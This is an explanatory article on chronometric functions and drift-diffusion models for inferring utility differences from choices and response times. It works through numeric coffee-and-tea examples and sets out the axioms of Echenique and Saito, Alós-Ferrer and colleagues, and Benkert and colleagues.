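An experiment by Bhui, described by Fudenberg and colleagues, avoids this problem. Participants watched dots moving left and right, chose a direction, and earned an amount proportional to the number of dots moving that way, so the experimenter knew the difference in payoff. Quick decisions were again more accurate, and a narrowing boundary fitted better than a fixed one. However, Tajima and colleagues cite an analysis of many datasets in which the use of narrowing boundaries varied strongly between tasks and between people.

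Even clear evidence that the boundary narrows would not prove that people stop optimally. If the cost of time can change during a decision, any boundary is optimal under some pattern of costs. The theory makes predictions only when combined with an assumption about costs, such as a constant cost per second.

### Comparison with the chronometric function

A chronometric function is what economists call a reduced form. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, use the term for the model by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues because it relates utility differences to response times without describing the process that links them. That model has a single draw of noise per choice, whereas in the drift-diffusion model noise arrives throughout the decision, and the response time depends on the whole path of the evidence.

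The drift-diffusion model with fixed boundaries gives the same choice probabilities as logit, but it predicts that when the customer chooses repeatedly between coffee and tea, orders for the two drinks take equally long on average. In the chronometric example, tea orders were slower. The drift-diffusion model also predicts slower tea orders if its boundaries narrow over time, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that such a boundary can be read as an inverse chronometric function.

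The two approaches differ more when circumstances change. Suppose the café is about to close and the customer has to hurry. In the drift-diffusion model, we can represent this by lowering the boundary from 1 to 0.5. With a drift of 1, the mean time falls from 0.76 to 0.23 seconds, and the probability of choosing the better drink falls from 88% to 73%. In the chronometric model, we could make r smaller, but this would not affect the choices, which depend only on the sign of v. To make the hurried customer less accurate, we would also have to change the noise, by an amount the model does not specify.

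The chronometric function doesn't commit us to a particular process. It can be useful even if evidence doesn't accumulate as the drift-diffusion model assumes, as long as larger realised differences in utility lead to faster choices. The drift-diffusion model is more informative if it is right, so it is important to test.

### Tests of the drift-diffusion model

*Testing the drift-diffusion model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2020) shows that the model can't fit every possible set of data, even if the boundary can have any shape. The test uses choices and times for a single pair of options to calculate the only drift and boundary that could have produced them, and then checks whether these also produce the observed distribution of times.

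Suppose the customer orders coffee 73% of the time, among both fast and slow orders, and takes 0.92 seconds on average. With σ set to 1, the calculation has three steps:

1. Measure how unbalanced the choices are, using (2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of coffee. For p = 0.73, this is about 0.46. If p varied with the time taken, we would average this quantity over all orders.
2. Divide by twice the mean time and take the square root. This gives a drift of √(0.46/1.84) = 0.5.
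3. Divide the log-odds of coffee, ln(p/(1 − p)), by twice the drift. The log-odds are 1 here, so the boundary is also 1. If p fell over time, the boundary would narrow.

These are the values we started with in the coffee example, and only one distribution of times is compatible with them. A researcher can simulate thousands of decisions with this drift and boundary and compare the simulated times with the real ones. If the two sets of times differ by more than chance would explain, no drift-diffusion model with symmetric boundaries and a constant drift can account for the data. The method fails if the drift is zero, because p is then one half whatever the boundary is.

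When there are several pairs of options, the boundary must also be the same for every pair, and the drifts must add up. If the drift is 0.5 for coffee against tea and 2 for tea against water, it must be 2.5 for coffee against water.

The paper reports results only for simulated data, so we don't know from it whether people's choices would pass the test. The test also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 choices between the same two options and a flexible estimate of the boundary, it wrongly rejected the model about 11% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. When the data came from a different process, in which a decision was equally likely to happen at any moment, the test detected this only 28% of the time. It did much better with simpler boundaries, but a researcher would need a reason to assume one.

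In *Measuring utility with diffusion models*, Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues (2023) applied the diffusion model to human choices from two earlier experiments. In one, 20 people learned how likely each of six Japanese characters was to win a fixed reward, then chose between all possible pairs. In the other, 70 people learned what different colours were worth, then chose between patterns of coloured squares. The researchers estimated utilities from the choices and average response times, without using the options' true values. They assumed fixed boundaries and additive drifts.

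When plotted, the estimated utilities were close to a straight line against the chance of winning and curved slightly upwards against the value of the squares. The model also fitted the choice frequencies and most of the average times well. This fit is not very strong evidence, because Berlinghieri and colleagues assumed the drift-diffusion model and did not compare it with any others. The match between the estimates and the true values is more convincing, since nothing in the method forced them to agree. That match held for the average participant but was weaker for individuals, especially in the experiment with characters.

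The one clear exception to the fit was that people chose between the most valuable options faster than the model predicted, as they had in other experiments. In the basic model, adding the same amount to both utilities doesn't change the response time, so this suggests that response times depend on more than the difference between the utilities.

One explanation is a race model, in which evidence for each option accumulates separately and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen. Choices between two good options are therefore fast. But according to Tajima and colleagues, race models generally describe human choices less well than models based on relative value. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan found that the drift-diffusion model made better predictions than one race model about choices between payments at different dates.

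## Why should response time grow without limit as the options become equally attractive?

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues impose the divergence requirement, that r(v) tends to infinity as v tends to zero, so that the model can produce every response time that might appear in the data. This purpose is technical, although the requirement can look like a claim that someone who found two options exactly equal would never choose.

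### Covering every possible time

The idealized dataset contains, for each pair of options, the probability of each choice and a distribution of response times for each choice. Every time above zero has a positive density, so some coffee orders take more than ten seconds, a few more than an hour, and some less than a hundredth of a second.

Suppose r had a ceiling, as r(v) = 1/(v + 0.1) does. This function is highest at zero, where it equals 10, so the model predicts that every order takes at most ten seconds. If 4% of coffee orders take longer, the model gives those orders zero probability. Changing the utilities or the noise doesn't help, because they only affect how often each difference occurs, and no difference produces a time above ten seconds. Raising the ceiling to a day doesn't help either, because a few orders in the idealized data take even longer. Only a function without a ceiling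 can fit such data, and a decreasing function has no ceiling only if it goes to infinity as v approaches zero.

Similarly, r must approach zero as the difference grows so that the model can explain very fast choices. If r never fell below 0.2 seconds, the model could not explain an order that took 0.1 seconds. Continuity is needed for the times in between. If r jumped from three seconds to two at some difference, the model could not explain an order that took two and a half. Together, the conditions ensure that each positive time corresponds to exactly one size of difference.

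This argument assumes that response times vary only because utilities do. If they also vary for other reasons, long times are possible even if the function has a maximum. Suppose the expected time is exp(1 − d) seconds, where d is the size of the utility difference, and distractions add random variation. The expected time is then 2.7 seconds for equal options and 1 second when the difference is 1. A choice can still take a minute, but most of the delay is then due to the random variation, so a very long time is weaker evidence about utility.

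### Functions that reach zero

The definition allows r to reach zero at a finite difference. For example, r(v) could be 1/v − 1 for differences below 1 and zero for differences of 1 or more. A choice would then take one second when the difference is 0.5, three seconds when it is 0.25 and nine seconds when it is 0.1.

This function doesn't work with logit or probit noise, which give some probability to differences of any size. With logit noise of unit scale and an underlying difference of 0.5, for example, the realised difference is above 1 on 38% of mornings and below −1 on 18%. The model would therefore predict that the customer makes 56% of all orders in exactly zero seconds. The idealized data contain no such cluster of zero-second orders, so r may reach zero only at realised differences that never occur.

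By contrast, functions that are positive everywhere, such as 1/v, need unbounded noise to allow response times arbitrarily close to zero. With 1/v, if realised differences never exceeded 4, no choice could take less than a quarter of a second.

In *Algorithmic Decision Processes*, a time of zero instead means that the outcome is certain. The model leaves out the time needed to see the options and respond. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that people have a positive probability of choosing each option, so their data contain no certain choices.

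### Fitting any data on one pair

A model rationalises a dataset if it reproduces the observed choices and response times exactly. Proposition 7 of the 2018 working paper by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues states that if the data cover only one pair of options, some model with a chronometric function always rationalises them. The proof derives the utilities from the response times.

Let p be the probability of coffee, and let F and H be the shares of coffee and tea orders finished by each time. The steps are:

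1. Pick any r that satisfies the definition and reaches zero at a finite difference. It doesn't have to be the true one.
2. For every time t, set the probability that v is at least r⁻¹(t) to pF(t), the share of all mornings that end in a coffee order within t seconds.
3. Set the probability that v is at most −r⁻¹(t) to (1 − p)H(t), the same share for tea.
4. Use the mean of the resulting distribution as the underlying utility difference, and choose any two utilities that far apart.

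Suppose the customer orders coffee on 60% of mornings, and we pick the function from above, r(v) = 1/v − 1.

| Time t | Coffee orders done by t | Tea orders done by t | r⁻¹(t) | Probability that v ≥ r⁻¹(t) | Probability that v ≤ −r⁻¹(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.5 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 0.25 | 54% | 30% |

These probabilities are consistent with each other because the share of finished orders can only grow over time. They also leave no gaps, because the density is positive at every time.

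The divergence requirement matters at v = 0. As t grows, r⁻¹(t) shrinks to zero, and the probabilities in the fifth and last columns rise to 60% and 40%. These add up to 100%, so a difference of exactly zero has probability zero. If r had a ceiling of ten seconds, no value of v would correspond to an order that took longer. We could only assign v = 0 to all the slower orders, and the model would then predict that each of them took exactly ten seconds.

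We could have picked a different function in the first step, such as r(v) = 1/v² − 1 for v below 1. A time of one second would then correspond to a difference of 0.71 instead of 0.5, and three seconds to 0.5 instead of 0.25. The distribution of v would change, but the fit would still be perfect, so a perfect fit to one pair is no evidence for the function used.

The first step requires a function that reaches zero because this keeps v within bounds and so guarantees that it has a mean. With r(v) = 1/v, the size of the difference is 1/t, so a choice that takes a thousandth of a second implies a difference of 1,000. If very fast choices are common enough, the average size of v is infinite. This happens, for example, with exponentially distributed times, whose density is highest at zero. The construction then fails, because the model defines the underlying utility difference as the mean of v.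 Benkert and colleagues suggest either excluding distributions without a mean at the start or adding the existence of the mean to the conditions the data must meet.

### The decision boundary as an inverse function

The construction is easiest to interpret when the data come from a drift-diffusion model whose boundary narrows to zero. As described in the previous section, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki approximated the optimal boundary by 1/(g + ht). If g and h both equal 1, the boundary is b(t) = 1/(1 + t). Solving for t gives t = 1/b − 1, the function we used in the table.

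A customer who chooses after three seconds does so when the evidence Z is 0.25 or −0.25. So if r is the inverse of the boundary, it converts the evidence at the moment of choice into the decision time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that the realised difference v in the constructed model is then the value of Z when the customer chooses. They interpret v as a signal about the underlying difference. The mean of v is the drift multiplied by the mean decision time, so it has the same sign as the drift but usually a different size.

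The function diverges because the boundary narrows to zero. Late in the decision, the customer accepts very little evidence, so a value of v close to zero means that the choice came very late. Other boundaries lead to different results:

- If the boundary levels off at 0.2, the customer never chooses with less evidence than that. The inverse goes to infinity at 0.2 instead of at zero, and v never falls between −0.2 and 0.2, a gap that the definition forbids.
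- If the boundary is fixed, the amount of evidence is the same for every choice and says nothing about the time. The boundary has no inverse, although some other r will still fit the data on a single pair.
- If the boundary reaches zero after ten seconds, the customer always chooses by then, and the inverse has a ceiling of ten seconds.

Experiments disagree about whether people's boundaries narrow. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) reports that most participants in a task about detecting a canoe's movement had narrowing boundaries, though not of the optimal shape. The researchers could observe the evidence at which each participant decided, so they did not have to infer the boundary from choices and times. A comparison by Hawkins and colleagues in 2015 favoured fixed boundaries for most participants. The canoe study suggests that people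 who have to decide very quickly may not have time to lower their boundary. Its method can't show that a boundary would reach zero, because it measures the boundary only at the times when people decided.

### Why nobody deliberates for ever

If v were exactly zero, r(|v|) would be infinite. Because v has a continuous distribution, this happens with probability zero. But v can come very close to zero, and how often it does determines how many extremely slow choices the model predicts.

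Take r(v) = 1/v and suppose that v is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. An order takes more than t seconds if v lies between −1/t and 1/t. For t = 10, the probability is

P(−0.1 < v < 0.1) = Φ(−0.4) − Φ(−0.6) = 0.345 − 0.274 ≈ 0.07

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For longer times the interval is so narrow that the density barely changes across it, and we can multiply its width, 2/t, by the density at zero, 0.352. The probability is therefore about 0.7/t. About 0.7% of orders take more than 100 seconds, and one in 5,000 takes more than an hour, although the median is only 1.3 seconds.

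The average time is infinite for r(v) = 1/v because each tenfold range of long times adds about the same amount to it. The share of orders that take longer than t seconds is about 0.7/t, so the density of long times is about 0.7/t². Orders that take between 10 and 100 seconds add the integral of t × 0.7/t² over that range to the average, which is 0.7 × ln 10, or about 1.6 seconds. Orders that take between 100 and 1,000 seconds add another 1.6 seconds, and so does every further tenfold range.

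With r(v) = v^(−1/2), an order takes more than t seconds only if v is within 1/t² of zero. The probability of this is about 0.7/t², so 0.7% of orders take more than ten seconds and 0.007% take more than 100. Each tenfold range of times now contributes about a tenth as much to the average as the one before, so the average is finite, at 1.62 seconds.

The difference between the two functions becomes clear if we leave out all orders above some limit and average the rest.

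| Longest time included (seconds) | Average with r(v) = 1/v | Average with r(v) = v^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.62 |

The average time is the integral of r(|v|)g(v), where g is the density of the utility difference v. Large differences add only a finite amount to the average because r is small there. If the density is positive and finite around zero, the average is finite exactly when the area under r between zero and some small difference is finite. For r(v) = v^(−a), that area is finite when a is less than 1.

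The condition on the density matters because the average decision time can be finite even when the inverse boundary rises as fast as 1/v near zero, as r(v) = 1/v − 1 does. Evidence that reaches a fixed boundary at 1 must already have reached this narrowing one, so the average can't be longer than with the fixed boundary. With the fixed boundary, the average is at most one second if the noise has unit strength. Late decisions, made when the evidence is near zero, are extremely rare in this model, and the density of v falls to zero there fast enough to offset the rise in r.

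### Functions with a slowest time

Benkert and colleagues, as noted earlier, replace the divergence requirement with a finite slowest time. Call it T, and call the fastest time s. One of their examples is

r(v) = s + 1/(|v| + 1/(T − s))

With a fastest time of 0.5 seconds and a slowest time of 10.5, this becomes 0.5 + 1/(|v| + 0.1).

| Realised difference v | With a slowest time of 10.5 | r(v) = 1/v |
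|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

As s goes to zero and T goes to infinity, the formula approaches 1/|v|. The other example is a straight line that falls from T by one second per unit of difference until it reaches s, and then stays there.

Benkert and colleagues also assume that all observed times lie between s and T, so these functions cover every observed time. The construction from Proposition 7 then works as before. Every order is finished by T, so none is too slow to have a place on the scale.

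Benkert and colleagues return to an unbounded range when they add noise and differences between people. A person's response time is then r(v) multiplied by their general speed and by a noise term. To remove the effect of general speed, the researcher divides by the same person's response time on a simple baseline question, such as one about marital status. Suppose two people each take ten seconds over a close choice. If one needed two seconds for the baseline question and the other half a second, their normalized times are 5 and 20. Because such factors can produce arbitrary response times, Benkert and colleagues let the range run from zero to infinity and use 1/|v| as their example. They don't specify a value for r at zero, since a difference of exactly zero has zero probability.

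### Can data test the requirement?

No finite set of observations can show that r diverges, because a function with a ceiling above the longest observed time could have produced the same data. For example, 1/v has no ceiling and 1/(v + 0.001) has a ceiling of 1,000 seconds, but they give 2 and 1.996 seconds at a difference of 0.5, and 10 and 9.9 seconds at 0.1. Even if 1/v is the true function and v is normal as before, there is a 49% chance that none of 1,000 orders will take longer than 1,000 seconds. If one does, it rules out that ceiling but not a higher one.

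A lack of very long response times doesn't refute divergence either, because the noise may rarely bring v close to zero, as in the model with the narrowing boundary.

With an assumption about the noise, data can show how steeply r rises over the range of observed times. If the density of v is roughly constant near zero, the share of orders that take more than 100 seconds should be a tenth of the share that take more than 10 if r(v) = 1/v, and a hundredth if r(v) = v^(−1/2). Telling these apart requires a lot of data, since under the second function only about one order in 14,000 takes more than 100 seconds. The data also can't show what would happen at even smaller differences.

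### Minimum times and deadlines

Real response times have a lower limit because people need time to see the options and move a hand. The simplest correction is to subtract this non-decision time from every observation, or equivalently to add it to r. Suppose it is 0.3 seconds and r(v) = 1/v describes the rest. An order that took 0.5 seconds had a decision time of 0.2 seconds, which implies a difference of 5. Without the correction, the implied difference would be 2. For an order that took ten seconds, the correction only changes the implied difference from 0.100 to 0.103. So a wrong estimate of the non-decision time distorts estimates of large differences much more than estimates of small ones.

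A deadline puts an upper limit on response time, and how to treat it depends on whether people know about it. If an experimenter stops people after ten seconds without warning, the researcher doesn't see the slowest choices, but r doesn't change. In the normal example with r(v) = 1/v, this would affect 7% of orders, and the researcher would know only that v was between −0.1 and 0.1 on those mornings. Those mornings should still count in the total, because the share of all mornings that end in a coffee order within t seconds then equals 1 − G(r⁻¹(t)) for every t up to ten. Dropping them would make the customer look more decisive than they are.

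If people know about the deadline, they may change how they decide. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* cites Frazier and Yu (2008), in which narrowing boundaries are optimal for perceptual decisions with a deadline. If the boundary reaches zero at the deadline, a function with a ceiling correctly describes response time.

People may also guess at the last moment, which makes many choices occur at nearly the same time. Benkert and colleagues exclude concentrations of choices at a single time from their framework, so a researcher would have to model the guesses separately.

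## Which sets of choices and response times can such a function fit?

With a single pair of options, some chronometric function always fits the data (see the previous section). Several pairs are harder to fit because the same utilities have to account for all of them. If the utility of coffee is 0.5 higher than that of tea, and the utility of tea is 2 higher than that of water, then the utility of coffee must be 2.5 higher than that of water. The time taken to choose between coffee and water then has to match the time the function gives for a difference of 2.5.

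Echenique and Saito worked out which sets of choices and response times a chronometric function can fit when there is no noise. A researcher can check their conditions directly on the data, without first estimating utilities or assuming a formula for them.

### Choices without noise

Without noise, a person who chooses x over y always does so in the same time, t(x, y). There are no ties in utility. A chronometric function fits if there are utilities u and a decreasing function r such that every choice of x over y satisfies

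u(x) − u(y) = r⁻¹(t(x, y))

Two conditions are clearly necessary:

- Monotonicity. If a person chooses x over y and y over z, then choosing x over z takes less time than either of those choices. The gap between x and z contains both of the smaller gaps.
- Time Transitivity. Suppose a person prefers x to y to z, and also x′ to y′ to z′. If x over y is at least as fast as x′ over y′, and y over z is at least as fast as y′ over z′, then x over z is at least as fast as x′ over z′. Both gaps in the first chain are at least as large as their counterparts, so their sum is too.

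Suppose a customer prefers drink a to b, b to c and c to d. The table gives two sets of response times, in seconds, that are identical except that the times for "a over c" and "b over d" are swapped.

| Choice | Original times | Times after the swap | Utility difference that fits after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over d | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| a over c | 2.5 | 2 | 2.7 |
| b over d | 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
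| a over b | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| b over c | 4 | 4 | 1.2 |
| c over d | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

The original times satisfy Monotonicity. For example, choosing a over c takes 2.5 seconds, less than the 3 seconds for a over b and the 4 seconds for b over c. But no chronometric function fits them. The customer chooses a over b faster than c over d, so the utility gap between a and b must be larger than the gap between c and d. If we add the gap between b and c to both, the gap between a and c must be larger than the gap between b and d. The customer should therefore choose a over c faster than b over d, but choosing a over c takes half a second longer.

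These response times violate Time Transitivity. Choosing a over b takes 3 seconds, b over c takes 4, and c over d takes 5, so choosing a over c should be at least as fast as choosing b over d.

After the swap, utilities of 3.7, 2.2, 1 and 0 fit the data. The differences in the last column fall as the times rise, so any decreasing curve through these six points can serve as r. We can always extend the curve to go to infinity as the difference approaches zero, so the divergence requirement does not change which finite, noise-free data sets can be fitted.

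Only the order of the times matters. Because r can be any decreasing function, we could double all the times or take their logarithms without changing whether the data fit. A dataset that fits therefore supports the claim that time falls as the utility difference grows, but it doesn't support any particular function, such as 1/v.

The conditions are still hard to meet. Without ties, the six times can come in 720 orders. For a customer who ranks the drinks from a to d, only 16 of these orders satisfy Monotonicity, and a chronometric function fits 10 of those 16. Times in random order would therefore have about a 1.4% chance of fitting one.

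### When the data determine the utilities

Echenique and Saito's first theorem needs two further conditions, which ensure that there are enough options to compare.

- Richness. Suppose a person chooses x over y faster than x′ over y′. Then there is an option z such that x over z takes exactly as long as x′ over y′, and an option w such that w over y takes exactly that long too. So we can mark off a copy of any smaller gap from either end of a larger one.
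- The Archimedean axiom. Take any two gaps, however small the first and however large the second. There is a chain of options, each better than the last by the small gap, that spans more than the large gap. We can't see the gaps themselves, but we can see that each step in the chain takes the same time as the small gap, and that the choice between its two ends is faster than the choice across the large gap.

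For example, suppose the options are whole-dollar sums, the person values every extra dollar equally, and r(v) = 1/v. Choosing $9 over $4 takes 0.2 seconds, and choosing $3 over $1 takes 0.5 seconds. Richness holds because choosing $9 over $7 or $6 over $4 also takes 0.5 seconds. The Archimedean axiom holds because there is no largest sum. It would fail for any finite set of options, since no chain can span more than the largest gap. It would also fail for someone who thinks that no amount of money makes up for the slightest risk to health, because gaps in money would never add up to a gap in health.

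The theorem applies to data that satisfy Richness and the Archimedean axiom. A chronometric function fits such data if and only if the person makes a choice from every pair, the choices are transitive, and the times satisfy Monotonicity and Time Transitivity. The utilities are then unique up to scale and origin, so any others that fit have the form αu + β, with α positive, and their inverse chronometric function is αr⁻¹.

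The dollar example shows why so little freedom remains in assigning utilities. Suppose we observe the times but don't know the utilities. Choosing $2 over $1 takes as long as choosing $3 over $2, and so on, so each extra dollar must add the same utility. Once we assign 0 to nothing and 1 to one dollar, the utility of every other sum is fixed.

Finite data determine much less. After the swap in the example with four drinks, utilities of 20.1, 10.1, 0.2 and 0 fit just as well as 3.7, 2.2, 1 and 0, even though the first set makes c and d almost equal. The times imply that the gap between b and c is smaller than the gap between a and b but more than half as large. They put no such lower limit on the gap between c and d.

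### Testing a finite dataset

With finitely many options, Monotonicity and Time Transitivity don't guarantee that such a function fits. Suppose that, in the original times, b over c takes 6 seconds instead of 4. The steps from a to b to c take 3 and 6 seconds, and the steps from b to c to d take 6 and 5. Neither chain is at least as fast as the other at both steps, so Time Transitivity doesn't apply to them, and no other comparison violates it. But still no such function fits, because the argument that a over c should be faster than b over d doesn't depend on the time for b over c.

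Echenique and Saito replace the two conditions with a stronger one about cycles. A cycle is a sequence of options that ends where it began, in which the person has chosen between each option and the next. A step in the cycle is an improvement if it leads to the option the person chose, and a worsening if it leads away from it. Because the cycle ends where it began, the utility gained in the improvements must equal the utility lost in the worsenings.

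The contradiction in the original times appears in this cycle:

| Step | Type | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| a to c | worsening | 2.5 |
| c to d | worsening | 5 |
| d to b | improvement | 2 |
| b to a | improvement | 3 |

Faster choices mean larger differences in utility. The choice between b and d was faster than the choice between a and c, so the customer gains more by moving from d to b than they lose by moving from a to c. Likewise, the choice between a and b was faster than the choice between c and d, so they gain more by moving from b to a than they lose by moving from c to d. After all four steps, the customer would be back at drink a but better off than before, which is impossible.

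Echenique and Saito call such a matching a compensation if each worsening is matched with its own improvement that is at least as fast. It is an overcompensation if some improvement is also strictly faster than its matched worsening or is left unmatched. Their Compensation axiom requires that no cycle has an overcompensation. It implies both Monotonicity and Time Transitivity.

The axiom also rules out ordinary inconsistency. Suppose someone chooses coffee over tea, tea over water and water over coffee. Each step from tea to coffee to water and back to tea is then an improvement, and all three improvements are left unmatched because there are no worsenings.

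If a finite dataset includes a choice from every pair of options, Compensation is necessary and sufficient for a chronometric function to fit it. Many experiments don't include every pair. With 20 options there are 190, and participants would get tired choosing from all of them.

When some pairs are missing, we may have to consider several cycles together. Suppose a person chooses between three drinks and between three snacks, but never between a drink and a snack.

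| Choice | Drinks (seconds) | Snacks (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Best over middle | 3 | 5 |
| Middle over worst | 4 | 6 |
| Best over worst | 2 | 1 |

A chronometric function can fit the drinks or the snacks, but no single function fits both. Both of the smaller gaps are larger for the drinks than for the snacks, so the gap between the best and worst drinks should also be larger than the gap between the best and worst snacks. The choice between the best and worst drinks should therefore be faster, but it isn't. To detect this contradiction with cycles, we have to match worsenings among the snacks with improvements among the drinks, and vice versa.

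Echenique and Saito's theorem for incomplete data therefore applies the same condition to collections of cycles. Single cycles are enough when the data include every pair, because we can then join two cycles into one by adding a step from a drink to a snack and, later, the reverse step. These two steps have the same response time but opposite directions, so they cancel out.

### Checking the conditions by computer

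A large dataset contains a huge number of cycles, but a computer doesn't have to search through them. It can look for the utilities directly. In the example with four drinks there are ten unknowns: the four utilities, and the value of r⁻¹ at each of the six observed times. Each choice gives an equation, such as

u(a) − u(b) − r⁻¹(3) = 0

and the requirement that r⁻¹ is positive and decreasing gives

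r⁻¹(1) > r⁻¹(2) > r⁻¹(2.5) > r⁻¹(3) > r⁻¹(4) > r⁻¹(5) > 0

All of these are linear in the unknowns, even though r can be any decreasing curve. Efficient algorithms can find a solution to such a system or show that there is none.

The link to cycles comes from a mathematical result known as a theorem of the alternative. If the system has no solution, we can combine its equations and inequalities, using each a whole number of times, to get the contradiction 0 > 0. With the original times, the inequalities that matter are

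u(a) − u(b) > u(c) − u(d)

u(b) − u(d) > u(a) − u(c)

Adding the inequalities gives u(a) − u(d) > u(a) − u(d), which is impossible. Echenique and Saito prove that every such contradiction corresponds to a collection of cycles with an overcompensation. So when no function fits, we can identify the choices responsible.

Reversing the inequalities between times gives a test for the opposite theory, in which response time increases with the utility difference. No dataset that includes all three choices from a transitive chain can fit both theories, because the choice between the best and worst options must be the fastest under one and the slowest under the other.

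### Earlier work on utility differences

Echenique and Saito's first theorem follows from a result in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, 1971), which gives conditions under which differences between numbers can represent a ranking of gaps between objects. Echenique and Saito rank the gaps by speed, treating the gap between x and y as larger than the gap between z and w if the choice of x over y is faster. The 1971 theorem then gives utilities whose differences match this ranking. Equal times correspond to equal differences, so r⁻¹ is the function that maps each time to its difference.

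The economist Gérard Debreu (1958) had studied the same problem for choice probabilities. In his model, a person chooses a over b at least as often as c over d exactly when u(a) − u(b) is at least as large as u(c) − u(d). His axioms don't carry over to response times because they rely on the probabilities of choosing a over b and b over a adding up to one. Response times have no such constraint, since we observe only the time for the option the person chose, and it can be any positive number.

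If we turn times into artificial probabilities by dividing them by some number T larger than the longest time, whether the data satisfy Debreu's axioms depends on T. For the four drinks, one axiom requires that the choice of a over d is at least as fast as that of b over c exactly when t(a, b) ≤ T − t(c, d). The choice of a over d is faster, so we need 3 ≤ T − 5. This is true if T is 10 but false if T is 6, and nothing about the customer determines which to use.

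Debreu assumed infinite data, as did Krantz and colleagues. Dana Scott (1964) found a condition for ranking utility differences that researchers can test on a finite set. He did not study response times, and Echenique and Saito note that his condition does not imply theirs.

### Noisy choices from several pairs

Echenique and Saito describe their analysis as a first step, since real choices and times vary from one occasion to the next. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* allows random choices but uses only the expected response time for each pair. Its condition is that pairs with shorter expected times also have lower error rates. It proves that, if the expected time doesn't depend on which option is the status quo, this condition holds exactly when expected times fall as the utility difference grows.

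Fitting the full distribution of times is harder. In the model by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the noise can differ between pairs, but r must be the same for all of them. We can convert the times for each pair into a distribution of v, as in the previous section, but the means of these distributions have to be consistent with a single set of utilities.

Data from a drift-diffusion model show how this can fail. If r is the inverse of a narrowing boundary, the mean of v is the drift multiplied by the mean decision time. Suppose the drift is 0.5 for coffee against tea, 2 for tea against water and 2.5 for coffee against water, with mean decision times of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3 seconds. The drifts add up, but the means of v are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.75, and the first two sum to 0.9. A different r might solve the problem, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed.

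They therefore suggest a weaker model, in which the mean of v only has to be positive when the first option is better and negative when it is worse. This model can fit any data from a drift-diffusion model with fixed or narrowing boundaries, as long as the options can be assigned utilities whose differences have the same signs as the drifts. However, its means no longer measure differences in utility.

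#### Conditions that rule out cycles

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give necessary conditions for their model to fit noisy data, but they do not try to find conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. Their conditions are easiest to explain for symmetric noise, where the option that a person chooses more than half the time has the higher utility. If the customer chooses coffee over tea on 60% of mornings, tea over water on 60% and water over coffee on 60%, no symmetric model can fit. If a dataset contains choices but no response times, a symmetric model can fit it whenever it has no such cycles.

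Response times add a further condition because they provide information about pairs the customer never faced. Suppose the customer orders coffee over juice 75% of the time, and let d be the underlying utility difference. Because the noise is symmetric, v is above 2d as often as it is below zero, on 25% of mornings. The coffee orders on mornings with v above 2d are the fastest third of all coffee orders, so the customer has made a third of the coffee orders by time r(2d). More generally, if the customer orders the more popular drink in a pair with probability p, the share of that drink's orders made by r(2d) is (1 − p)/p. We can call this time the critical time for that pair.

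The critical time falls as the underlying difference grows, so we can use it to compare juice and milk even if the customer never chose between them:

| Pair | Critical time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Coffee over juice | 2 |
| Coffee over milk | 1 |
| Juice over water | 3 |
| Milk over water | 1.5 |

Suppose coffee is better than both juice and milk, and water is worse than both. Juice is closer in utility to coffee than milk is, so juice must be better than milk. But juice is also closer to water than milk is, so milk must be better than juice. No symmetric model with a single chronometric function can produce these data.

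Because critical times depend only on underlying differences, we can also apply Echenique and Saito's test to them. The test can detect problems that the conditions about cycles of preferences miss. Suppose the original times for the four drinks are critical times. The customer's majority choices form a consistent ranking, and there are no missing pairs to draw inferences about, so there is no cycle of preferences. But no utilities fit these critical times, so no symmetric model can fit the data.

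If the noise can be asymmetric, the more popular drink isn't always the better one, so the model might fit a cycle of 60% majorities. This could happen if, for one pair of drinks, the majority choice was slow and the opposite choice was fast. Response times reveal some preferences whatever the shape of the noise. The model can fit only if these preferences don't form a cycle, so at most two of the three majority choices can reveal a preference in this way.

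#### A necessary and sufficient condition

Benkert and colleagues answer the general question in an appendix to the 2026 version of their paper. The researcher first decides which noise distributions and chronometric functions to allow. Each set consists of a reference example and everything that we can obtain from it by stretching or shifting the scale in permitted ways. Requiring r to be the same for every pair, for instance, means that every pair must use the same stretch. The test then has four steps:

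1. Convert the times for each pair into a distribution H of utility differences, as if the reference chronometric function were the true one.
2. Take the reference noise distribution for the same pair, G*.
3. Find an increasing function L that turns one into the other, so that G*(L(x)) = H(x) for every x. If both distributions are strictly increasing, there is only one such function.
4. Check whether L combines a permitted change to the noise with the reverse of a permitted change to the chronometric function.

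A model fits the data if and only if such functions exist for all the pairs together. If each pair's noise can have any distribution and no utilities link the pairs, such functions always exist. So data can contradict the model only if the researcher restricts the noise or requires the utility differences to add up across pairs.

With logit noise of unit scale and the same r for every pair, the condition is that the log-odds of a morning ending in a coffee order within t seconds equal the underlying difference minus r⁻¹(t). In the earlier coffee and tea example, the underlying difference was 0.5 and 37.8% of mornings ended in a coffee order within one second. The log-odds of 37.8% are −0.5, so r⁻¹(1) must be 1.

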